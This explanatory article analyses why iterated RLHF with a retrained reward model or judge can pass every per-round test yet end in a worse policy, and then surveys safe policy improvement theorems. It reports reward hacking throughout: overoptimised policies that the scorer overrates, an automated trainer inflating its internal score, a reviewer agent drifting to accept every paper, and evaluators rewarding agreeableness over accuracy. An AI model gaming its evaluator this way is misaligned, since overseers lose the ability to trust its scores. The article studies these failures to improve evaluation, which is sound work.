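# When the evaluator is retrained each round: why a series of approved improvements can end in a worse policy

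## What is compared with what in each round?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can state as a rule, such as whether a reply helps the person who asked. People cannot judge every answer the model produces during training, so developers first train a second model, the scoring model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as "an ongoing post-training process" in which developers rarely stop after a single pass and keep updating the preference data, the evaluation prompts and the scoring model.

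After each round, a developer will want to know whether the language model improved. The developer can check this with the scoring model, but that model is different each round.

### One round of the loop

The language model under training is the *policy*. For any prompt it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities. Call the starting policy π_0, the policy after round k π_k, and the last one π_K. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write out a round as an algorithm, which comes down to four steps:

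1. The current policy, π_{k−1}, produces two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Labellers mark the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number, to agree with those labels.
4. They optimise the policy against the reward model, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The result is π_k.

A loop with a per-round test adds a fifth step, a comparison of π_k with π_{k−1}, before the next round begins.

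The scheme doesn't specify whether the reward model trains on only the newest pairs or on every pair since round 1. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines the loop the second way, adding each round's pairs to the existing dataset. Developers can also either continue training the policy from π_{k−1} or restart from π_0 each round with the newer reward model. If they restart, π_k is not a revision of π_{k−1}, but the test still compares the two.

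### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Labellers never supply such numbers. They only say which of two answers is better, so training needs a formula that turns two scores into a prediction about a choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

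If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)) over the labelled pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the better answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so training pushes the scores of preferred answers up relative to those of rejected ones.

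The formula uses only the difference between the scores. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted preferences, so the labels don't determine where zero lies. The constant can also differ between prompts, because labellers compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the likelihood depends only on differences within a prompt. A reward model could therefore add 10 to the score of every answer about cookery, subtract 10 from the score of every answer about tax, and fit the data equally well.

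Developers who want reward scores to have a zero point have to choose one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers shifted the reward model so that answers written by their labellers scored 0 on average (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

Suppose the round-1 reward model gives π_1 an average of 2.1 and the round-2 reward model gives π_2 an average of 1.4. We can't tell from these averages which policy is better, because the drop could come from the policy, from a shift in the reward model's zero point, or from both.

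The size of a point can vary between reward models. In principle, one point multiplies the odds of preference by about 2.7, but the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, so a model that trains longer on pairs it already ranks correctly can end up with larger gaps and no better ranking. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) normalises score gaps for this reason before comparing reward models, and Wolf and colleagues rescale each reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 before they measure how far two of them disagree. This kind of rescaling doesn't help track progress, because if each round's scores have mean 0 on that round's own answers, every policy in the series averages zero. Fixing the zero on a common set of answers, as with the InstructGPT demonstrations, is better, but it only aligns the averages on that set.

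Some developers instead use a *judge model*, a general language model that compares or grades answers according to written instructions, sometimes with a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. Grades from different rounds can be compared only if the judge and the rubric stay the same, even though a grade out of ten looks like an absolute measure.

### Overoptimisation, and the reason for retraining

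A reward model estimates what people want, and training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highly under that estimate. At first this mostly produces better answers. Later it produces answers that the reward model overrates, such as long, confident ones that are no more helpful. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the learned score almost always keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls. This pattern is called *overoptimisation*. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can score well on new prompts too, but the score is a flawed measure of what people want.

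Studying this with human labellers would be expensive, so researchers simulate it with a set-up that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced. A large fixed model, the *gold reward model*, stands in for human judgement and labels the pairs. A smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model only. Researchers then score the policy with both. According to Lambert's summary in *Lecture 9*, the gold model in the original experiments had 6 billion parameters and the smaller ones had between 3 million and 3 billion. The larger of these let the policy train further before its gold score began to fall. Coste and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. One limit of the simulation is that the gold model is itself a learned model and may be easier to imitate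 than people are.

These experiments plot the scores against how far the policy has moved from where it started. The measure is the *KL divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

The KL divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy π_ref is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π favours answers that π_ref would seldom produce. If π_ref splits evenly between two answers and π splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, although people in the field often call it one.

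Developers also use the divergence to keep the policy close to a reference policy. They train the policy to maximise the score minus β times its divergence from the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A large enough β can stop overoptimisation, but it also reduces performance. In the noisy-label experiments by Coste and colleagues, a policy trained against a single reward model needed a β of 0.2 to avoid the decline, and it lost a good deal of performance as a result. Overoptimisation still occurs when β is too small. With β at 0.0001, the first-round policies of Wolf and colleagues fell to negative gold scores once the divergence passed about 200 nats.

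Retraining is meant to keep the reward model reliable as the policy changes. The first reward model has seen only answers from π_0, so its scores become guesses once the policy produces text unlike anything in that training data. Labelling the new policy's answers gives the next reward model examples of this text, including the overrated answers, which labellers can now mark down. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) states the aim as letting the reward model track the shift in the policy's outputs. This is a good reason to retrain, but how well it works has to be tested by experiment.

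Retraining the reward model each round has two side effects on measurement. First, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, the policy's current behaviour determines what the next reward model learns from, so the two are no longer independent. Second, the reward model lags behind the policy. In round k, it learns from answers by π_{k−1} but has to score answers by π_k, which did not exist when the labellers did their work.

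### Three forms of the per-round test

Call whatever scores policies in round k the *evaluator*, S_k, whether it is a reward model, a judge model or a rubric. S_k(π) is the average score that it gives to answers from policy π over a set of prompts. The *true objective*, J, is what the developer actually wants, and J(π) is how well π achieves it. The *evaluator error* is the difference between the two:

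e_k(π) = S_k(π) − J(π).

Outside simulations, nobody observes J in full, so nobody observes e_k either. The definition also assumes that S_k and J share a unit. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the level of e_k is too. Adding 5 to every score raises the error for every policy by 5, so what matters is how the error differs between policies.

When average scores are compared, the new policy passes if S_k(π_k) ≥ S_k(π_{k−1}). Both scores come from the same evaluator, so the arbitrary constant cancels. Constants that differ between prompts also cancel if both policies answer the same prompts. The comparison is therefore legitimate, unlike the comparison of 2.1 with 1.4 above.

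It can also be very easy to pass. Suppose S_k is the reward model that the policy has just trained against, training started from π_{k−1}, and the penalty measures divergence from π_{k−1}, an option that Gauthier and colleagues mention for practical iterative algorithms. The old policy has zero divergence from itself, so its penalised score is simply S_k(π_{k−1}). If training ends no lower than it began, then

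S_k(π_k) − β · KL(π_k ‖ π_{k−1}) ≥ S_k(π_{k−1}),

and π_k passes with room to spare. On the training prompts, at least, such a pass shows that the optimiser worked and little else. The guarantee lapses if developers restart from π_0 in each round, or if they test with an evaluator that played no part in training.

**Win rate.** Both policies answer each prompt, the evaluator picks the better answer, and the new policy passes if it wins at least half the time, with ties counting as half a win. This suits judge models that return only a verdict. A policy can pass this test even though its average score falls. If it gains 0.1 points on seven prompts out of ten and loses a full point on the other three, it wins 70% of the comparisons while its average falls by 0.23. An average can also rise while some items get worse, so *SAGE* (2026), a method for agents that revise their own skills, compares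 old and new versions item by item. The opponent also changes each round, so win rates of 55% in rounds 1 and 2 mean that π_1 beat π_0 and π_2 beat π_1, possibly according to two different judges.

**Accept-or-reject gate.** A gate uses either measure to decide whether a newly trained candidate replaces the old policy. If the candidate passes, it becomes π_k; if it fails, the old policy stays, so π_k = π_{k−1}. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, study such gates for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools but keep the same underlying language model. The common "greedy" gate accepts any candidate whose average score on a fixed validation set beats the current version's. In their experiments, on average, nearly 46% of the updates it accepted were not improvements. The experiments did not retrain an evaluator, but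 the validation samples were small and the agents had seen the same tasks in earlier rounds. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a stricter gate that rejects ties and that the system under test cannot edit.

With a gate, a record of passed tests is less informative than it sounds. When a candidate is rejected, the old policy stays in place and its score under S_k is unchanged. If the gate uses average scores, every round therefore satisfies S_k(π_k) ≥ S_k(π_{k−1}) by construction. A gate that uses win rates does not guarantee this, since a candidate can win most comparisons and still lower the average.

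Even an evaluator that never changes can approve a series of updates that make a program steadily worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which a program can solve all twenty tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 20 to 10. The gate accepts every update because losing a solution that was too slow to count doesn't lower the score.

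In that example one gate scored every version, so the last program at least beats the first on the gate's own measure. When the evaluator is retrained each round, even that is not guaranteed. Round 1 compares π_1 with π_0 under S_1, round 2 compares π_2 with π_1 under S_2, and so on up to round K. In a run of more than one round, none of these tests compares π_K with π_0. But the developer started with π_0 and will release π_K, so they care about the cumulative change, J(π_K) − J(π_0). If every round passes its test, what follows about J(π_K) compared with J(π_0)?

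## Why do improvements in every round not add up to an improvement overall?

The answer depends on the evaluators' errors, which the tests do not measure. Because S_k(π) = J(π) + e_k(π), the true change in round k is

J(π_k) − J(π_{k−1}) = [S_k(π_k) − S_k(π_{k−1})] − [e_k(π_k) − e_k(π_{k−1})].

The first bracket is the *margin*, the amount by which the new policy outscores the old one under the current evaluator. The second is the *error change*, which is positive if the evaluator overrates the new policy more than the old one. If the margin is 0.01 and the error change is 0.04, the new policy passes the test but is 0.03 worse than the old one.

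Adding up all K rounds gives the cumulative change. On the left-hand side, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

J(π_K) − J(π_0) = Σ [S_k(π_k) − S_k(π_{k−1})] − Σ [e_k(π_k) − e_k(π_{k−1})],

where both sums run from k = 1 to K. This holds for any policies and any evaluators. If every round passes, no margin is negative, so the margins add up to zero or more. The tests put no limit on the error changes, and the last policy is worse than the first whenever the error changes add up to more than the margins.

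*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports an internal score and an outside score for each of several rounds in which an automated system trained a 30-billion-parameter language model. Between rounds 2 and 3 the internal score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, largely because the system had found a way to do better on equation problems, while the outside score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. If the outside score stands in for J, the margin of 0.09 was made up of a 0.01 gain in J and 0.08 of error change. In round 4 the internal score fell to 0.89, so a per-round test on that score would have rejected the new policy, even though its outside score of 0.86 was the highest of the run.

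### One evaluator for the whole run, or a new one each round

Suppose a single evaluator S, with error e, scores every round. When we add up the changes in error, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for the true values, and leave e(π_K) − e(π_0). If the error never exceeds ε in either direction, this sum is at most 2ε. So if the score never falls, the last policy can be worse than the first by at most 2ε, however many rounds there are. The same bound follows directly from the scores, because S(π_K) is at least S(π_0) and each is within ε of the true value.

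*EvolveNet* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind. Its system revises a *harness*, the program that controls a language model's prompts, tools and error checks, without changing the model itself. A server merges revisions from several users and accepts the merged harness if its accuracy on a validation set is no lower than before. The validation set never changes, so apart from measurement noise, the final harness can't score lower on it than the original did. In three-round experiments, performance on separate test tasks rose in all five settings, for example from 57.3% to 70.7% on database queries.

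Now give each round its own evaluator. Over two rounds the error changes add up to

e_1(π_1) − e_1(π_0) + e_2(π_2) − e_2(π_1).

The two terms for π_1 would cancel if both rounds used the same evaluator, but with two evaluators, e_1(π_1) − e_2(π_1) remains. This equals S_1(π_1) − S_2(π_1), the drop in π_1's score when the second evaluator replaces the first (assuming both use the same zero point). So π_1 can pass round 1 with an inflated score, after which π_2 only has to beat the lower score that π_1 gets in round 2.

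If no error exceeds ε, each round's error change can still be as large as 2ε, and the changes need not cancel across rounds. The guarantee therefore weakens to a loss of at most 2Kε over K rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.02, a fixed evaluator limits the total loss to 0.04, while retraining the evaluator each round raises that limit to 0.40 after 10 rounds and 1.00 after 25. A limit of 1.00 covers the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing.

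*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that faces this problem because it deliberately replaces its evaluators during a search for better agents, though only at set checkpoints. The guarantees for the agents cover the period between checkpoints, when the evaluator stays the same, and the system discards the old evaluator's scores at each replacement. The paper also gives a lower bound on how much the evaluators themselves improve when the standard for choosing them changes at each checkpoint. This bound subtracts 2η and δ per checkpoint, where η is the largest error in the estimated scores and δ is the largest change that the new standard makes to any evaluator's value. These deductions add up over many checkpoints, much as the terms of 2Kε do.

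### Accumulated error

Losses can come close to 2Kε even when the evaluators are only slightly wrong. In the following example, every evaluator scores every policy to within 0.02 of its true quality. The table gives the true quality of the first four policies and the scores that the tests use.

| | π_0 | π_1 | π_2 | π_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Evaluator 1 | 0.78 | 0.79 | | |
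| Evaluator 2 | | 0.75 | 0.76 | |
| Evaluator 3 | | | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each new policy beats the old one by 0.01 under the current evaluator, while true quality falls by 0.03. If this continues for ten rounds, every new policy passes its test and true quality falls from 0.80 to 0.50. In the identity, the margins add up to 0.10 and the changes in error add up to 0.40, so the cumulative change is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30.

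This is *accumulated error*, a large total loss made up of small losses, each within the error of an evaluator that stays roughly accurate. Comparing π_0 with π_10 using any one of the ten evaluators would have revealed the decline, because each is accurate to within 0.02 and would give π_0 at least 0.78 and π_10 at most 0.52. Even comparing π_0 with π_2 would have been enough, since π_2 could score at most 0.76. The decline goes undetected only because each evaluator is used to compare neighbouring policies.

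The example assumes that every evaluator underrates the old policy and overrates the new one. We would expect the overrating when training has just pushed the new policy towards high scores from the same evaluator. The underrating isn't essential. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an evaluator that scores the old policy correctly and overrates the new one by 0.04 produces the same margin.

Much of the loss would disappear if the errors had no consistent direction. If the changes in error were independent between rounds, averaged zero and had a typical size of 0.04, their total would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. After ten rounds it would typically be about 0.13, and it could be in the policy's favour. The bound of 2Kε describes the worst case. But the average is unlikely to be zero, because a candidate whose score is too high by chance is more likely to pass than one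 whose score is too low.

Real gains can also outweigh a gate's mistakes, at least when the validation set stays fixed. The greedy gate that Gao and colleagues tested accepted many changes by mistake, but the final agents still beat the original ones on separate test tasks in all six combinations of benchmark and model, with average gains of 8 to 36 percentage points. The largest fall from an earlier version to a later one averaged about 5 points.

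A gate that deliberately tolerates small losses has the same problem as one that misses them. Gao and colleagues' more careful gate runs a statistical test and tolerates losses below 10 points. Their lower bound on its final gain subtracts the tolerated loss for every accepted update. Over the 30 rounds in their experiments, these deductions could in principle exceed the whole scale. In practice, the largest fall under this gate averaged at most 0.27 points in any setting.

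Everything so far assumes that ε limits the evaluator's error on the policies that the tests compare. A low *average* error over many policies is not enough. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple construction in which 101 policies have true values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The evaluator scores all of them correctly except for two neighbours, say those worth 0.80 and 0.79, whose scores it swaps. Its average error is only about 0.0002, but if training proposes replacing the 0.80 policy with the 0.79 policy, the evaluator approves the replacement even though it is worse.

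With a fixed evaluator, the loss would stop at 0.01, but with retraining it can continue for a whole run. Suppose the second evaluator swaps the scores of the policies worth 0.79 and 0.78, the third swaps the scores of those worth 0.78 and 0.77, and so on. After 80 rounds the policy is worth 0, even though it has passed every test and each evaluator's average error was only 0.0002. Random updates would be extremely unlikely to hit the one misjudged pair every time, but training searches for high scores, and overrated policies have high scores.

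### Shared shift

In the accumulated-error example, the developer could use any evaluator to compare the last policy with the first. That remedy fails if the evaluators change in the same direction as the policy.

Suppose the developer wants accurate answers, so J is accuracy. Evaluators also give credit for agreeableness, and later evaluators give more:

S_k = accuracy + w_k × agreeableness, where w_k = 0.1k + 0.05.

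In round k, training raises the policy's agreeableness by 0.1 and lowers its accuracy by 0.01k. The extra agreeableness adds 0.1 × w_k = 0.01k + 0.005 to the score and the lost accuracy subtracts 0.01k, so in every round the new policy scores 0.005 higher than the old one and passes.

| Round | Weight on agreeableness | Accuracy change in this round | Score change in this round | This evaluator's score for π_10 minus its score for π_0 |
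|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.01 | +0.005 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.005 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.05 | −0.10 | +0.005 | +0.50 |

After ten rounds, agreeableness has risen by 1.0 and accuracy has fallen by 0.55. The last evaluator scores the final policy 0.50 higher than the first policy, a much larger margin than the 0.005 in any single round. The first evaluator scores the final policy 0.40 lower. A developer who compared the two policies using only the newest evaluator would conclude that the run had been a great success.

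This is *shared shift*, in which successive evaluators change in the same direction as the policy, so the latest one scores the whole path as an improvement. The change from one round to the next is small, and each update from round 2 onwards would have failed the previous round's evaluator by only 0.005. But over the run, the weight on agreeableness grows sevenfold, and by round 10 the policy loses ten times as much accuracy for the same gain in agreeableness as it did in round 1.

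Error can accumulate even when every evaluator remains accurate, but in this example the later evaluators become inaccurate. If π_0 has an agreeableness of zero, the last evaluator's error on π_10 is 1.05, about twice the loss in accuracy. A bound based on the largest error still holds, but 2Kε is 21, which is too large to be useful.

The final policy counts as worse here because J is accuracy. If users had come to value agreeableness as much as the last evaluator rewards it, the final policy would be better and the first evaluator would be out of date. An old evaluator is therefore not automatically the right judge of a new policy. The scores are the same in both cases, so they show that the two evaluators disagree but not which is closer to J. Only evidence from outside the loop about what users want can show that.

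### What a fixed evaluator can miss

In the earlier example of a gate with a time limit, the evaluator never changed. Moser and colleagues state it in general form, as Proposition 2 of their paper, with 2k tasks. After i updates, the program

- solves i tasks within the limit,
- solves 2k − 2i tasks correctly but too slowly, and
- fails the remaining i tasks.

The timed score is therefore i, and the true score, which counts correct solutions at any speed, is 2k − i. Over k updates the timed score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

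This does not contradict the result for a fixed evaluator, which bounds the loss only in terms of the evaluator's largest error. Here that error is large. At the start, the program can solve all 2k tasks but its timed score is 0, so the error is −2k. By the end, the two scores agree and the error is 0. The error therefore changes by 2k over the run, while the margins add up to k, so the true loss is 2k − k = k.

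Because the evaluator is fixed, the loss still has a limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The true score falls from 100% to 50% of the tasks whether the chain has ten updates or a thousand, and the steps in a longer chain are just smaller. The decline has to stop there because every task the program solves in time also counts towards the true score, so the true score can never be lower than the timed score. Once the two scores are equal, the gate cannot accept an update that lowers the true score further.

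A developer can't make a loop safe just by freezing the evaluator. The limit of 2ε is useful only if ε is small, and training against a fixed evaluator tends to find policies on which the evaluator's error is large. Iacob and colleagues compared fixed and replaced evaluators in a system where one agent writes scientific papers and another reviews them. When they never replaced the reviewer, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, far above the acceptance rate for human authors in the same data. This fixed reviewer agreed with human accept-or-reject decisions 78% of the time. When they replaced reviewers and added pressure to reject machine-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, agreement was 95%, give or take about 10 points.

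A fixed evaluator with errors of up to 0.20 and ten successive evaluators with errors of up to 0.02 both limit the loss to at most 0.40. Over ten rounds, retraining therefore gives a better guarantee only if it makes the largest error more than ten times smaller. This standard is very demanding because it assumes that every round's error goes the wrong way by the full amount. If the errors partly cancel, a much smaller improvement in accuracy would justify retraining. But with a fixed evaluator, the maximum loss doesn't grow as the run gets longer.

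### Win rates can go round in a circle

The cancellation for a fixed evaluator relies on average scores. If the test uses win rates instead, approved updates can lead back to the starting policy, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which every answer has a quality from 1 to 9 and the better answer always wins. There are three policies, and each picks one of its three answers at random:

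- A gives answers of quality 2, 4 or 9.
- B gives answers of quality 1, 6 or 8.
- C gives answers of quality 3, 5 or 7.

Any two of these policies have nine equally likely pairings. A beats B in five of the nine, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. A loop that starts with A can replace it with C, then C with B, and then B with A. Each new policy wins 56% of its comparisons with the one it replaces, yet after three rounds the developer is back to the original policy. All three policies have an average quality of 5, so a test based on average quality would have shown three ties.

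A small change to the example produces a steady decline. If each of A's answers is 0.5 worse when the loop returns to A, their qualities are 1.5, 3.5 and 8.5, and A still beats B in five of the nine pairings. If C and B drop by the same amount on the next lap and the pattern continues, average quality falls by half a point every three rounds, from 5 to 0 after 30 rounds, yet every update still wins 56% of its comparisons. The same judge scores every round and always picks the better answer. No limit like 2ε applies to win rates, because a policy can win most of its comparisons and still have a lower average.

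Model judges add inconsistencies of their own. A judge may prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which makes its preferences *intransitive*. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the triples of summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge. But each document had 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, the share reached two thirds with one judge. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so these judges were much more consistent than chance.

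Newer judges are not always more consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Splitting the judgement into a checklist doesn't remove the problem. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) tested judges with checklists on several answers from the same 7-billion-parameter model and often found cycles once there were enough answers to compare. A training loop is close to this situation because successive policies tend to give similar answers.

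Cycles between single answers matter less once a developer averages over many prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models were intransitive on 4% to 8% of prompts. The rate was highest when the three models were of similar quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23%. But they found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, and only a few when it judged each pair in a single random order.

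This suggests that one good judge, used carefully, will rarely rank whole policies in a circle. The evidence is weaker for training loops, because those 20 models ranged from small open models to the strongest commercial ones of the time, while neighbouring policies in a loop may be almost equal in quality.

If one fixed judge grades each answer separately and the developer compares average grades, the comparisons can't form a cycle, because numbers have an order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) makes this point and finds that asking judges to reason before comparing two answers made their preferences less transitive, though their verdicts became more accurate. Xu and colleagues also found more intransitive preferences when the judge reasoned first.

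Grading answers separately does not prevent cycles when the judge changes between rounds. Suppose the first judge favours detailed answers and the second favours brief ones. Training makes the policy's answers longer in round 1 and shorter in round 2. Each judge is consistent and both updates pass, but the policy ends up back where it started. We can therefore infer little from the evidence on fixed judges about how often a loop with retrained judges will cycle.

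### What a passed test does imply

If developers know nothing about the evaluator's error, a pass in round k shows only that the new policy scores at least as well as the old one under S_k on the test prompts. Performance on the true objective could have changed by any amount in either direction, so the test gives no information about it. Developers usually know something about the error, however, and the test then gives some information about the true objective.

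If an evaluator's error on each of two policies is at most ε, its estimate of the change between them is off by at most 2ε. Wang and colleagues state that such an evaluator therefore gets the direction right whenever the true change is larger than 2ε, so a new policy that is worse by more than that cannot pass. This makes the per-round test useful against sudden failures. For example, even a mediocre evaluator should reject an update that makes a model produce gibberish. The test is much weaker against gradual decline, where each step is small enough to fall within the 2ε margin.

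The ordinary test requires only a margin of zero, but if the new policy wins by more than 2ε, its true quality must have risen. If every margin is at least m, the cumulative change in true quality over K rounds is at least K(m − 2ε), so the improvements do add up when m is above 2ε, even with a new evaluator each round. With ε = 0.02, ten rounds that each passed by 0.05 would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.10.

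In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that revise their own prompts, code and tools. Their gate accepts an update only if its guaranteed gain is positive. The guaranteed gain is the estimated gain minus deductions for estimation error and for possible losses on tasks the agent already handled well. They prove that, with high probability, the true improvement over the whole run is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains, even though later updates depend on earlier ones.

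The theorem assumes a fixed reward and a fixed distribution of tasks, with a deduction from the total for any accumulated change in the tasks. Under those conditions, the estimation error comes from testing on a limited sample, and the developer can calculate how large it might be. A retrained reward model can also be wrong in ways that more test prompts won't reveal. If it overrates confident answers, scoring a million of them only gives a more precise measurement of an inflated average. The formula K(m − 2ε) still holds, but the developer has to base ε on something other than the size of the test set.

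Even without a firm limit on the evaluator's error, a pass makes it more likely that the policy improved if, among the updates that training actually proposes, the evaluator passes real improvements at a higher rate than it passes declines. How much more likely depends on how common real improvements are and how often the evaluator passes declines. Passes from many rounds count as separate evidence only if the evaluators' errors are reasonably independent. If ten evaluators all reward agreeableness, for example, their ten passes are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

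A better policy can also fail the test if evaluation error raises the old policy's score more than the new one's, as would have happened in the fourth round of *A-Evolve-Training* on its internal score. A strict gate therefore prevents some declines but also rejects some improvements.

The best-known theorems on safe policy improvement guarantee that quality will not fall from one step to the next. These guarantees add up over a run because the same reward is used to measure every policy.

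## What do proven safe-improvement methods promise, and what do they assume?

These theorems come from reinforcement learning, where the standard model of a task is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next word or word fragment.

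The quality of a policy is its *return*, the average total reward it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The reward function is part of the task's definition and doesn't change when the policy does, so the return serves as J.

The theorems also use the *value* of a state, which is the expected return from following a policy from that state onward, and the *advantage* of an action. The advantage is how much the expected return rises if the agent takes that action once and then goes back to its policy.

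### Small steps from the current policy

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts from a weakness of greedy updates. In *policy iteration*, an algorithm calculates the value of each action under the current policy, then greedily switches to the most valuable action in every state. If the values are exact, the new policy is never worse. If they are off by up to ε, the new policy can be worse by as much as 2γε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that is 198 times ε, because the policy can repeat a small mistake at every step.

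Their alternative, *conservative policy iteration*, creates a new policy that follows the old one with probability 1−α and the greedy one with probability α. A small α keeps the agent mostly in states that the old policy visits, where the algorithm can measure how good the greedy policy's actions are. The expected gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible loss from reaching unfamiliar states grows roughly with α², so the gain is larger than the loss when α is small enough.

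Let A be the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits, and let rewards lie between 0 and R. Kakade and Langford rescale returns to the same range. If A is positive, setting α = (1−γ)A/(4R) guarantees that

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ A²/(8R).

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.4, the new policy follows the old one 99% of the time and improves the return by at least 0.02. The guarantee applies to the return from a starting distribution that the developer chooses, ideally one that includes states the policy would rarely reach by itself.

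The guarantee also limits how long the process can last, because returns can't exceed R. The algorithm can take at most 8R²/A² steps with an average advantage of A or more, which is 50 steps in this example. This limit holds only if the reward is fixed. If the reward changed between steps, a policy could gain 0.02 at every step indefinitely.

Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the result to any pair of policies:

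J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · KL_max, where C = 4γA_max/(1−γ)².

Here L(π_new) is the old policy's return plus the advantages of the new policy's actions, counted over the states that the old policy visits. KL_max is the KL divergence between the two policies in the state where they differ most, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side in every round never lowers the return.

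The right-hand side depends on the current policy, so it changes every round, as a retrained evaluator does, yet the gains still add up. If we treat the right-hand side as the evaluator S_k, then e_k(π_{k−1}) = 0, because for the old policy the divergence is zero and L equals the true return. For any other policy, S_k is at most the true return, so e_k(π_k) ≤ 0. The error change is therefore never positive, and the true improvement is at least as large as the margin. This follows because S_k is exact for the old policy and never overestimates any other, and a reward model trained on preferences has neither property.

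The proof assumes exact advantages, and the penalty is severe. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of just 0.001 nats lowers the guaranteed return by about 40 units. Schulman and colleagues note that the steps the theory recommends would be very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a chosen limit on the average divergence. It tended to improve steadily in their experiments, which included simulated walking and Atari games, but it no longer has a guarantee against decline. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that such a step can lower return by at most an amount that depends on the limit.

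Work on language models still relies on the bound. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states it for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem. If the checker stays the same, the reward does too, so the bound can apply across the whole run. A loop that retrains its reward model does not keep the reward fixed in this way.

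### Guarantees from recorded data

In some fields, a developer can't try out a new policy before relying on it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives crop management and clinical tests as examples, because results can take years. The developer has only a dataset of states, actions and rewards that an existing policy produced, and wants a new policy that is very likely to be at least as good.

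In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues published a version of *high-confidence policy improvement*, which estimates a new policy's return by reweighting the results recorded under the old policy. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 30% of the time, the result of that action counts three times. The algorithm then calculates a lower bound that the true return exceeds with high probability, and the developer compares this bound with the old policy's known performance.

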